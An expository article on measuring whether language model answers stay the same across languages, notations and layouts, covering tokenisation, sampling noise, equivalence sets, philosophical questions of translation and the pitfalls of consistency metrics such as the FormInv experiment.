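# Invariance of language model behaviour across languages, notations and formats

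## Content, surface form and the three ways to vary it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it piece by piece, using statistical patterns from a very large body of writing. People can ask it the same question in English or Hindi, in sentences or equations, in a paragraph or a table. The exact string of characters the model receives is the *surface form*, and the content is whatever a reader who understood all the versions would take them to have in common. Researchers who study invariance want to know whether a model's answer stays the same when only the surface form changes.

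### One inference in six forms

Take a very simple piece of reasoning. If it rains, the ground is wet; it rains; so the ground is wet. Logicians call the pattern modus ponens. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, use it as a sample item from TriForm, their benchmark for studying what happens inside models. With small changes of wording, its six forms look like this:

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
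| English prose | If it rains, the ground is wet. It rains. So the ground is wet. |
| Chinese prose | 如果下雨,地面就会湿。下雨了。所以地面湿了。 |
| French prose | S'il pleut, le sol est mouillé. Il pleut. Donc le sol est mouillé. |
| Python code | `def modus_ponens(p, q): return q if p else None` |
| Logical notation | P → Q, P ⊢ Q |
| Labelled steps | P1: P->Q; P2: P; Rule: MP; Conclusion: Q |

In the logical line, the arrow means "if … then" and ⊢ means "from which it follows that". The Python function returns q when p is true and nothing otherwise. Neither mentions rain, so they may not have quite the same content as the sentences.

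The English, Chinese and French rows differ only in natural language, which is the *linguistic axis*. Rewording within one language ("the ground gets wet whenever it rains") is paraphrase and does not count as a change along this axis. The *symbolic axis* covers changes in the system of signs, such as going from the English sentences to Python or to the logical line. It also includes much smaller changes, such as writing 1/2 for 0.5.

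The *structural axis* varies layout while language and notation stay fixed. The last row of the table varies notation too, because it replaces words with letters and arrows as well as splitting the text into labelled steps. A change to layout alone would keep the English sentences and put them under the headings "Premise 1", "Premise 2" and "Conclusion", or in a record in JSON (a plain-text data format with named fields inside curly brackets).

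A *single-axis test* changes the language, the notation or the layout, and holds the other two fixed. A *crossed design* includes combinations, such as a Chinese question inside a JSON record, to measure their joint effect. It is not obvious in advance whether crossed designs justify the extra work, or whether changing notation or layout reveals anything that changing language does not. Yuan and Su argue that switching between natural languages is a fairly mild test because they share so much structure, and that code and mathematics are more demanding.

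This is partly right, but it must depend on the language. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, uses Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, as a rough guide to what models train on. It puts English at about 41% of the archive and Fijian at about 0.0001%. Python is common on the web. For a model whose training text contained almost no Fijian, going from English to Fijian could well be a larger change than going from English to Python.

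### What reaches the model

A *prompt* is the text that a person or another program sends to a model. Software splits the prompt into *tokens* before the model processes it. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* describes a token as anything from a single character to a whole word, with an average of about four characters in English. "Red", "red" and "red" with a leading space can each have a different token. Every token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model works on the resulting list of numbers.

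Developers usually build that vocabulary with byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together, until there are roughly 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Common strings get their own entries, while rare ones stay in fragments. The University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) compares how several vocabularies split a request for a train ticket to Tokyo. With GPT-4's vocabulary, the English sentence takes 13 tokens, the French 19 and the Russian 28, and the French word *voudrais* is split into "v", "oud" and "rais". GPT-5's larger vocabulary reduces the French to 15 tokens and the Russian to 14, and the Mandarin version takes 12, fewer than the English.

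The model therefore receives the six versions of the rain inference as six different lists of numbers, with almost no tokens in common. Changing the layout also changes the list, since line breaks, brackets and field names all take up tokens. Nothing in the lists marks them as versions of the same inference. A pocket calculator that accepts both 0.5 and 1/2 converts them to the same internal value by a rule that a programmer wrote, but a language model has no such rule written into it. If it treats two forms alike, it does so because of its training, and we can only find out whether it does by measuring.

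### Why one prompt can get two answers

The *same* form can also produce different answers, which complicates measurement. A model generates its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software then picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the output should be deterministic, "at least theoretically", as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) puts it.

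Some models, including GPT-5, do not let users choose that setting. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) therefore ran one task three times. The overall success rate stayed close to 96% in each run, but the number of valid outputs differed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

Setting the temperature to zero, where that is possible, does not guarantee identical outputs either. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

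The cause is that computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes to 0 if the machine adds the first pair first, and to 0.1 if it starts with the last pair. A server handles many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the sums. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny numerical difference determines which one the model picks, and the rest of the text builds on that choice. Once He replaced the routines with versions that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds the number and version of the processors to the causes, and warns that in models that reason at length, an early rounding difference can grow into a different line of reasoning.

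Queens is part of New York City, so the Feynman texts differed there only in wording. Sometimes the answer itself changes. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) repeated ten arithmetic prompts on each of five systems with the temperature at zero. Four systems gave the same answers again. The fifth, Mistral Small 4, changed one of its ten answers from 33.79 to 33.7925.

Differences of this sort, between a model's answers to the identical prompt, are *sampling noise*. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the name "prediction noise" and separates it from "data noise", the luck of which questions happen to be on a test. The two add up:

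total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Wang also counts the effects of prompt formatting as prediction noise. That is reasonable for deciding which of two models is better when the format is not of interest. A study of invariance measures the effect of format, so it has to separate that effect from the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt.

The effect of random variation between runs is easy to underestimate. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly on 80% of runs, whatever the language, and the runs are independent. If it is asked once in English and once in French, the chance that exactly one reply is right is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. The chance is the same for two runs in English, so it would be a mistake to attribute the difference to French.

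### Accuracy and consistency

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. In the simplest case, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, and the model's score, called its accuracy, is the average over all questions. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has 164 questions.

Consistency is a different quantity, which is easiest to see by asking a few questions in more than one form. The answers below are invented.

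| Item | Right answer | English prose | Chinese prose | Equation | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | always right |
| B | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 | always wrong in the same way |
| C | 45 | 45 | 40 | 45 | right in some forms |
| D | 9 | 7 | 8 | 11 | wrong in different ways |

This model would score 50% on a benchmark in English alone and 25% on one in Chinese alone. The English results don't distinguish A from C or B from D, even though the model is less reliable on C than on A. Across all the forms, the model is consistent on two of the four items, A and B, but it is right in every form only on A.

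The versions of one item that are supposed to carry the same content make up its *equivalence set*, and the version that serves as the reference, usually plain English prose, is the *canonical form*. Write a₁, a₂, …, aₖ for the model's answers to the k members of the set, after removing harmless differences of notation so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as one answer, and y for the right answer. Then:

- the model is *invariant* on the item if a₁ = a₂ = … = aₖ;
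- it is correct in every form if each of these answers also equals y.

A model that answers an item correctly in every form is invariant on that item, but so is a model that gives the same wrong answer in every form. Atta-Duncan counts items like B, which are invariant but wrong, separately so that nobody mistakes agreement across forms for knowledge.

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) includes a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each type of fact, such as the same birthplace for every person. Its answers are therefore 100% consistent across rewordings, but only about 23% are correct. Consistency is valuable only alongside accuracy, so a report needs to give both.

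### Where the test comes from

The idea of checking a program against itself is older than language models. Software testers often lack an "oracle", a means of knowing the right output. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, suggested running the program again on an altered input whose output must have a known relation to the first output. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. It is hard to check that a path through a large network is the shortest, but if every link runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. A tester can therefore swap the two points, and a different distance reveals a bug even if nobody knows the true distance. Equal distances do not prove the program right, since both may be wrong, as in item B.

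The known relation need not be sameness. Another of their examples is solving simultaneous equations. Swapping two equations should not change the solution, but swapping two columns of coefficients should swap the two matching entries in the solution. This property, where the output should change in step with the input, is called *equivariance*. It applies to tests across languages because the proper reply to a German question is usually the German version of the English answer.

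In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the method to language software with CheckList, a fault-finding toolkit that they said was inspired by metamorphic tests. In a CheckList invariance test, the tester changes a text in a way that should not affect the program's output, then checks whether the output stays the same. For example, if a passenger writes that an airline should fly to Cuba, replacing Cuba with Canada should not change whether the program rates the message as positive or negative. The test works on unlabelled text because nobody has to rate the message by hand first. The swap does change the content, but not in a way that matters for the rating.

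The ParaRel collection, which Elazar and colleagues published the following year, keeps the content fixed and varies the wording. It contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, each pattern with a blank for the model to fill. A model that completes "Homeland premiered on …" with one television channel should not complete "Homeland originally aired on …" with another. Elazar and colleagues call the patterns quasi-paraphrases because they did not require strict logical equivalence. Only contradictions count against the model, so it can give a city as someone's birthplace in one answer and that city's country in another without being marked inconsistent.

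ParaRel is entirely in English prose, so it doesn't vary language, notation or format. More recent tests vary at least one of these. Atta-Duncan's test rewrites quantities, for instance 3/4 L as 0.75 L, and *InvariantBench*, by Wasi, Khan and colleagues, presents each of 1,200 problems in four equivalent forms.

### Why the form of a test matters to its users

Atta-Duncan observes that a benchmark typically presents each question in one surface form. Its score is therefore evidence about that form. Burkert and colleagues point out that companies now deploy models in a hundred or more languages, while evidence of how well the models handle those languages lags far behind. This gap affects the companies, the researchers who compare models, and the people who use them in their own language.

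Notation and layout add to the problem, and in practice they seldom change one at a time. Suppose a hospital chooses a model because it scored well on English exam questions with doses in milligrams, then uses it on patient records stored as JSON files, with notes in Polish and doses in micrograms. The exam score carries over if the model's answers are invariant across all these changes. Otherwise, the hospital would need to test the model on the kind of records it keeps.

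## What counts as the same content in another language, notation or layout

A model needs to give two inputs the same answer only if they have the same content. Testers have to decide whether they do before the test begins, which is often harder than it seems. If they treat inputs with different content as equivalent, a good model will look inconsistent.

### Invariance and equivariance

Write x for an input, f(x) for the model's answer, and T for a change of form, such as translating the input into German or turning it into a table. In its simplest version, invariance means that

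f(T(x)) = f(x)

Testers discount harmless differences of notation by choosing a rule c that puts answers into a common form and requiring c(f(T(x))) = c(f(x)). Atta-Duncan adds that c must produce a value for every reply, so a reply the software cannot read breaks invariance. How much c should ignore depends on the purpose. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) lets the equals sign stand for several kinds of sameness, including sameness of wording, meaning and final answer. For example, two solutions that reach 36 by different routes have the same final answer but different wording.

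Translation calls for equivariance instead, since "Munich" in an English answer should become "München" in a German one:

f(T(x)) = T(f(x))

On the left, we translate the question and then get an answer. On the right, we get an answer to the original question and then translate the answer. Both routes should end in the same place. (Strictly, T does two jobs here, since it acts on questions on the left and on answers on the right.)

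Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a Sudoku example in *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models*. Rotating a puzzle by 90 degrees rotates its correct solution too. Rotating the model's solution back before comparing it with the solution to the original puzzle reduces equivariance to invariance. Translating a German answer back into English has the same effect, provided the translation is correct.

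Test designers can often avoid this step. Atta-Duncan changed metres to centimetres in the problem but still asked for the answer in metres, so the correct number stayed the same. Free text is harder to compare. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) needed to recognise "1 de enero" and "January 1st" as the same answer, so they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to match and analyse the replies. They checked 80 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 92%. If the comparison is wrong about 8% of the time, those errors could be mistaken for a small inconsistency in the model being tested.

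Because of sampling noise, f(x) is a set of probabilities. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) therefore defines approximate invariance through the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose a model answers "12" on 80% of English runs and 70% of French runs, and "14" on the rest. The distance is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1, whereas exact invariance would give zero.

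Mathematicians usually require the changes T to form a *group*, which roughly means that any two can be combined and any one can be undone. The eight rotations and reflections of a Sudoku board form a group, but translations do not, because a sentence translated into German and back seldom returns word for word. Hong and colleagues had the same difficulty with their changes to code and mathematics, so they compared validated pairs of original and rewritten problems instead. Anyone building an equivalence set from translations should likewise check each version against the canonical form, because in a chain of ten paraphrases, each can be close to the one before it while the last is far from the first.

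*Test-Time Symmetrization* (2026) applies both definitions to the *target*, meaning the right answer. This helpfully distinguishes whether the right answer changes with the form from whether the model's answer does. A model should be invariant only where the target is.

### Criteria and hard cases for each axis

| Axis | What must stay fixed | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | The truth conditions, the presuppositions and what the question asks for | Words, grammar, script |
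| Symbolic | The value or relation, with its precision and any conditions on it | The signs that express it |
| Structural | Every field, its value and its relation to the others | Line breaks, brackets, any order that carries no meaning |

The *truth conditions* of a sentence are the circumstances in which it would be true. Its *presuppositions* are what a speaker who uses it takes for granted. "When did the factory stop polluting the river?" presupposes that the factory once polluted the river, and translating it as "Does the factory pollute the river?" loses this presupposition.

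*Invariant Atoms* (2026), a study of models' internal representations, lists changes that alter meaning: changes to an entity, attribute, relation, negation, quantity, time or intent. Its list of harmless changes is a less convincing guide to equivalence sets, because it includes turning a sentence into a question or a command. "The window is shut", "Is the window shut?" and "Shut the window" are about the same window but call for different replies.

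**Language.** Most difficulties in translation come from localisation. Suppose a maths problem in which a pen costs $2 and a notebook costs $3 is being translated for pupils in India. The translator has three options, each suited to some purpose. Only keeping the dollar prices preserves the truth conditions. Writing ₹2 and ₹3 preserves the arithmetic but makes the prices absurd. Converting at the exchange rate gives sensible prices but changes the sums and probably makes them harder.

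Different translators will make different choices. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) compared how Claude, GPT and Gemini localised people, foods, festivals and other such items in maths word problems, across seven languages. All three models took the same action, such as keeping or replacing an item, in 62.5% of 2,163 cases, and had both the same action and the same wording in only 33.5%. Many of the substitutes may be equally good for teaching, but a tester who lets a model localise the items no longer has a single equivalence set, because the set's members depend on which model localised them.

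Even a faithful translation can fail to test what the original tested. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint safety-testing exercise in which one team judged the answers to Cantonese prompts from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt, meant to test whether models would help with wrongdoing, concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the prompt involved no wrongdoing for a model to refuse. The problem came from the jurisdiction, so an English prompt judged under Canadian law would have had it too.

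**Notation.** Expressions clearly have the same content when they are exactly equal, such as 1/2 and 0.5 or 2 m and 200 cm. One third has no finite decimal, so 0.33 is a different number, and Atta-Duncan admits only fractions whose decimals terminate. A six-foot fence is 1.8288 metres high, so a translator who writes 1.8 has changed the problem slightly. Even equal values can imply different precision. An engineer may read "0.50 m" as a measurement to the nearest centimetre, which "half a metre" does not suggest.

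It is harder to judge whether code has the same content as a question in English, because code also gives a procedure. Yuan and Su's TriForm benchmark has items on the greatest common divisor, such as that of 48 and 18. The answer to the English question is 6, and a program has to find it by some method, perhaps Euclid's repeated division or trying every number from 18 downwards. These two programs are equivalent if only the result counts, but each specifies a method, which the English question does not. Sometimes code and ordinary notation also give different results. In ordinary arithmetic 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 is true, but Python evaluates `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` as false because of rounding.

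**Layout.** Hong and colleagues reorder the definitions in a maths problem and swap independent lines of code, neither of which affects the answer. A programmer can swap x = 2 and y = 3 because neither line depends on the other, but not x = 2 and x = x + 1. Prose has similar dependencies that are easier to miss. For example, "she took the tablet and felt sick" suggests a different cause from "she felt sick and took the tablet".

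Numbered lists, headings and fields can also add content. A numbered list of symptoms looks like a ranking. A heading such as "Main complaint" picks out one symptom that the original paragraph may have mentioned only in passing. Blank fields are a particular danger in medical records. If a doctor's note doesn't mention allergies and the JSON version has the entry "allergies: none", the conversion has added a fact, and a model that then recommends penicillin more readily is responding correctly to that fact.

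### The six-form example, checked

Yuan and Su use a program to generate all six forms of each TriForm item from one specification. They say this ensures "exact semantic equivalence", but the rain inference from the previous section does not support that claim.

The English version asserts that if it rains the ground is wet, that it is raining, and that the ground is wet. The Chinese and French versions make the same assertions. If it is not raining, all three versions contain a false premise.

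The logical line, P → Q, P ⊢ Q, is correct whether or not it has rained, because it shows only that Q follows from the two premises, whatever P and Q stand for. An inference about a flat battery and a car that will not start would be written the same way. Nobody could therefore recover the English from the formula, although a bilingual reader could recover it fairly well from the Chinese.

The Python function is further from the English. The example defines it but never runs it, so it contains no claim that it is raining and reaches no conclusion. It also lacks the first premise. Calling `modus_ponens(True, False)` returns False without raising an error, although those arguments describe rain on dry ground, which the English sentence rules out. The labelled steps are closer because they set out two premises and a conclusion, though these are about letters rather than rain. They also name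 the rule of inference, which the English leaves unstated.

So the three natural-language versions share a *statement*, while the other three share at most a *schema*, the general pattern of which the statement is one instance. This affects any comparison between axes. If a model treats English and Python less alike than English and French, the cause may be the change of notation, or that the Python version no longer mentions rain. Not every TriForm item has this problem, since an expression like (7 + 3) × 4 − 8/2 can keep its numbers in any notation. Adding a key (P = "it is raining", Q = "the ground is wet") to the formula, and giving the program the facts and running it, would fix the inference item.

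### Consistency as a sign of understanding

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) argue in *From Form(s) to Meaning* that invariance bears not only on a model's reliability but also on whether it grasps meaning at all. They start from the German philosopher Gottlob Frege, who asked in 1892 why "a = b" can be informative when "a = a" is not, even though a and b are the same thing. For example, it was a discovery that the morning star is the evening star, both being the planet Venus. Frege answered that an expression has a *reference*, the thing it picks out, and a *sense*, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same reference but different senses.

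Ohmer and colleagues also draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of language lies in its effect on the world. They argue, roughly, that understanding an expression means understanding how it relates to the world, and that expressions in different languages can relate to the same part of the world. A speaker who understands two such expressions, and knows that they are equivalent, should therefore answer questions about them in the same way. On this view, a model whose answers depend on the language has probably learned something about the forms of the expressions and not about what they stand for.

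The condition "and knows that they are equivalent" is essential. Frege's own example shows that a rational person can believe different things about the morning star and the evening star. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* gives a more everyday example. If Mary is the Dean, Tom, who understands both expressions, may believe that the Dean sings well without believing that Mary does, because he hasn't heard of her appointment.

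Ohmer and colleagues deal with this by having the model write the alternative version itself. The model answers a set of questions, translates or paraphrases them, and answers the new versions, and they calculate the share of answers that match. Since the model produced the translation, it can hardly have failed to recognise the equivalence. They concede that they use "sense" loosely, since two expressions can differ in form and still have the same sense in Frege's terms.

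In one of their illustrations, the model names Marrakesh as Morocco's capital in English and *Marrakesch* in German. The capital is Rabat, so the model is consistent but wrong. They regard such cases as better evidence of a shared underlying representation than consistent right answers, because a model could easily learn "Rabat" separately from English and German text but is less likely to arrive at the same mistake independently in each language. This argument is plausible for odd mistakes but weaker for tempting ones like Marrakesh, which is famous in both languages.

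Ohmer and colleagues found inconsistencies in GPT-3.5 on every task they tried. They would not have concluded that the model understood even if it had passed, because a model could master each form separately. They think the test mainly provides evidence against understanding.

What passing such a test shows about a model also depends on how meaning is defined. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, separates *inferential* semantics, the relations between pieces of text, from *referential* semantics, the relation between text and the world, and argues that language models have both. Consistency across languages is direct evidence only of the inferential kind. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) holds that words have meaning only through speakers' intentions and other attitudes. This would make the test irrelevant to meaning, since a program without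 intentions could be perfectly consistent. Invariance matters in practice however this dispute is settled, because a patient needs the same dose whether the software reads the English or the Polish record.

### The language equivariance proposal

*Alignment from equivariance*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggests borrowing equivariance from image recognition as a way to make AI systems morally consistent. In one example, changing the name of a person who has committed embezzlement should change the name in the model's advice and nothing else. *Language equivariance* extends the idea to translation. For an agent that speaks English and German, the thought goes, moral beliefs should survive translation from one language to the other. For yes-or-no questions this only requires "yes" to go with "ja". For longer answers, the procedure has seven steps:

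1. Ask the model a question in English.
2. Record its English answer.
3. Have the model translate the question into German.
4. Ask it the German question.
5. Record its German answer.
6. Ask it whether each answer is a reasonable translation of the other.
7. If it replies "yes", count it as language-equivariant on that question.

The procedure is meant to show what a model "means" independently of its wording, without decoding the model's internal workings. It takes few resources and works for questions with no agreed answer, such as many moral questions.

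The procedure's weakness is that the same model writes the translation, answers both versions and judges the results. Suppose the question is whether a parent may read a child's diary if the child seems to be in danger, and the German translation drops the condition about danger. The model might answer "no" to both versions and pass, even though it answered two different questions. A lenient judgement in step 6 would also hide a real difference. The procedure can also unfairly fail a model that translates poorly but gives consistent moral advice in both languages.

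Having bilingual people do steps 3 and 6 would remove most of this problem, but it would also change what the test measures. Ohmer and colleagues use the model's own translations because an outside translation might not be equivalent "according to the model", so their version tests the model's consistency with itself. But German speakers will write questions in ordinary German rather than the model's German, so for users the outside translation is the better test. If a test uses the model's own translations, someone else should at least check them. Ohmer and colleagues had native speakers check the translations of their simple factual questions, and the speakers found them mostly accurate, with slips such as Dutch *nummer* where *getal* would have been better.

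### Quine's doubt about translation

All of this assumes that a correct translation exists, which the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out his best-known example. A translator hears a speaker of a wholly unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The translator writes down "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "gavagai?" when other rabbits, or an owl, appear. But whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached parts of a rabbit, and the speaker's answers therefore fit "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" equally well. Quine held that nothing beyond observable behaviour could determine which translation is right, and concluded that there is no fact about which one is.

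Quine's thesis that translation is indeterminate does less damage to equivalence sets than one might expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes two claims. The first is that rival translations could differ over what the parts of a sentence refer to, while the sentence as a whole has the same import. A test that compares whole answers would not register the difference. The second is that entire sentences could have rival translations with different import, all equally correct. That would matter a great deal, but the claim has no realistic examples, and Quine eventually called it a "conjecture". He did not deny that people translate successfully. He judged success by whether conversation went smoothly, and claimed that more than one translation might meet that standard.

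*Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), a course handout of extracts from Quine's work, includes his remark that we could translate English "perversely" into English by going into the foreign language with one translation manual and coming back with another. A round-trip test might therefore change a sentence even if both manuals were acceptable, so a change does not prove that either translation system made an error. If the sentence returns intact, this shows that the two directions are consistent with each other, but not that the foreign-language version is good.

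Two versions of a test item have the same content only by some standard of translation, so a study should report who translated the items and what standard they used. If competent translators disagree about how to translate an item, a model's inconsistent answers to it are poor evidence of a fault in the model.

### When the form carries information

Another objection is that people choose a language or format for reasons that a good answer may take into account. *Alignment from equivariance* makes a similar point about images. If every photograph in a satellite survey has the same scale, a program that ignores scale could not distinguish a truck from a toy truck on a lawn. Equivariance is therefore desirable only for differences that carry no useful information.

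Mor-Lan and colleagues at Google Research built LocQA, a test of 44 questions in 12 languages, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" and "What is the legal drinking age?", with answers for 49 places. The right answer depends on where the user is, and the only clue to that in the prompt is its language. A perfectly invariant model would give the American emergency number to somebody asking in Japanese. Across 32 models, about 50% of replies in languages other than English gave the American answer, compared with the 26% expected because some other places share that answer.

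A question's language only partly indicates where the user is, though. French is an official language of 29 countries, so a request in French for the emergency number doesn't show which country's number the user needs. The helpful reply would list several possibilities or ask where the user is.

Medicine has both sorts of question. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, point out that a drug works the same way everywhere, while screening guidelines differ between countries that have the same evidence. For example, the American guideline for deciding who needs osteoporosis treatment combines bone density with a risk tool of about 10 variables, and the one for German-speaking countries uses a tool with more than 50.

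Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether medical answers should be consistent across languages or adapt to the culture of the language. On average, 54% of medical professionals and 61% of language-technology researchers chose consistency, compared with 19% of anthropologists. Respondents had to choose one policy for all medical questions, so some of the disagreement may come from their having different questions in mind. Bui and colleagues also warn against treating language as a stand-in for culture, since a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires.

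Format can also be a clue to what the user needs. A request in JSON has probably come from a program, which needs a bare value in a named field, while somebody who writes a worried paragraph may want an explanation. The length and tone of the reply can reasonably differ between the two, but any dose it gives should be the same.

### Where to demand invariance

A model's answer should stay the same across languages, notations and layouts if the right answer doesn't depend on anything these could reveal about the user.

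| Question | Same answer in every form? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What is 15% of 80? | Yes | The answer does not depend on who asks |
| How does aspirin relieve pain? | Yes | The mechanism is the same everywhere |
| What is the emergency number in Switzerland? | Yes | The question names the place |
| What is the emergency number? | No | The answer depends on the place, and language is a partial clue |
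| At what age should bowel cancer screening start? | Only if the country is given | Guidelines differ |
| How should I open a formal letter? | No | The convention belongs to the language of the letter |

The two emergency-number questions suggest handling doubtful cases by adding the missing context to the prompt. If a model answers differently in French and German, but gives the same answer once both prompts name Switzerland, it was using the language as a clue to the place. If the answers still differ, the model has failed to be invariant on a question where it should be.

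Moral and political questions are harder to sort, because it is often unclear what the user wants to know. "Is it wrong to eat meat?" could be a request for the model's best judgement or for the prevailing view where the user lives. The prevailing view, like the emergency number, may vary with the place. If the user wants the model's best judgement, a change of language gives the model no reason to change its verdict, though it may well choose different examples for readers in Delhi and Dallas.

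## How consistency is scored, and how scores mislead

Once testers have an equivalence set for each item, they have to turn the model's answers into a score. They can do this in several ways, and the same model can look consistent on one score and inconsistent on another.

### Five common measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | Accuracy in the canonical form minus accuracy in another form | Changes in opposite directions cancel |
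| Best-to-worst spread | Accuracy in the easiest form minus accuracy in the hardest | Grows with the number of forms |
| Pairwise agreement | Share of all pairs of forms that get the same answer | Counts a repeated mistake as agreement |
| Full-consistency rate | Share of items the model gets right in every form | Falls as the number of forms rises |
| Invariance Gap | √(p(1 − p)) for each item, where p is the share of its forms the model gets right | Zero for an item that is always wrong |

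In an invented example, the right answer to an item is 12. A model answers 12 to the English, Chinese, French and equation versions, 10 to the table and 14 to the JSON record. It is right in four of six forms, so p = 2/3. The six forms make 15 pairs, and only the 6 pairs among the four right answers agree, so pairwise agreement is 40%. (A tester who compared only whether each answer was right or wrong would count the two wrong answers as agreeing too, and get 47%.) The item fails the full-consistency criterion. Its Invariance Gap is √(2/3 × 1/3), or about 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5, which occurs when the model is right in exactly half the forms.

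The accuracy gap and the spread need many items, and both can hide many changes in individual answers. In Atta-Duncan's test of quantities, Mistral Small 4 got 91.6% of 1,000 problems right in the canonical form and 91.4% after a change in the notation for proportions (between 25% and 0.25, for example). The gap is only 0.2 points, but 44 problems went from right to wrong and 42 from wrong to right. Tran (2026) reports a similar result in *perturber*, a library of small edits to prompts: swapping easily confused words barely changed any model's accuracy, but changed about fifty answers for each model.

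*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the mark for a model's answer to the original question with its most common mark across rewordings. Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% by both measures on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, but the two marks differed on 23% of the questions. Answers could also be marked "not attempted", so some of these changes were from a wrong answer to no answer.

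The spread also grows with the number of forms, even if the form has no effect. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 200 items right, whatever the form. Luck alone would produce a spread of about 3 points between two forms and about 9 points across ten.

Pairwise agreement does not have this problem, because its expected value is the same for two forms as for ten. It does depend on accuracy, since a model that is nearly always right will usually give the same answer to every form. A related measure counts how many different answers a model gives to one question. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) applied this measure to six wordings of multiple-choice questions and found that only a minority of models consistently gave a single answer.

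*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) proposed the Invariance Gap for true-or-false statements, where getting the same mark in every form means giving the same answer. With open answers, a model can give a different wrong answer in each form and the item will still have a gap of zero. *RoParQ* (2025) uses a similar score called XParaCon, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation of accuracy across three rewordings. An average deviation of 0.25 gives a score of 2, and 0.125 gives 3.

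Across nine models, the average Invariance Gap correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (r = −0.965). Thomas and Thomas dismiss this correlation as a consequence of the formula, which contains only p. Accuracy does determine the gap for a single item, but it doesn't determine the average gap across items. A model that gets half the items right in every form and the rest wrong in every form has 50% accuracy and an average gap of 0. A model that gets every item right in half of the item's forms has the same accuracy but an average gap of 0.5. Thomas and Thomas still had good reason to prefer the full-consistency rate as their main measure, because it counts only answers that are both stable and right.

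### The FormInv experiment

Thomas and Thomas took 103 theorems from Mathlib, a library of mathematics that the proof-checking program Lean has verified. GPT-4o then reworded each theorem in up to eight ways:

- using synonyms;
- rephrasing "every" and similar words;
- switching between active and passive;
- changing the notation;
- changing connectives, such as "if and only if" to "exactly when";
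- reversing a comparison;
- replacing a term with its definition;
- restating the theorem in another mathematical idiom.

This produced 657 rewordings, a little over six per theorem. Lean had verified only the canonical statements, so the rewordings relied on algebra software, templates and human review. All of this is in English and most of it is paraphrase, but the same scoring problems arise with any equivalence set.

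Nine models judged the statements true or false at temperature zero. On the first 50 theorems, accuracy ranged from 86.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.4% for DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini. Full consistency on the same theorems ranged from 50% for Haiku to 82% for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o. On all 103 theorems, full consistency was 54.4% for Haiku and 83.5% for DeepSeek V3.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted that √x ≥ 0 for every real x but rejected 0 ≤ √x, which is the same inequality. (Lean defines the square root of a negative number as 0.) Sonnet failed 16.7% of these reversed comparisons and GPT-4o failed none. On rewordings that unpacked a definition, GPT-4o failed 10% and Sonnet 6%. The choice of rewordings can therefore affect which model scores better. However, the 16.7% seems to come from a small number of items, since Sonnet's failure rate on reversed comparisons was 8.3% on the full set.

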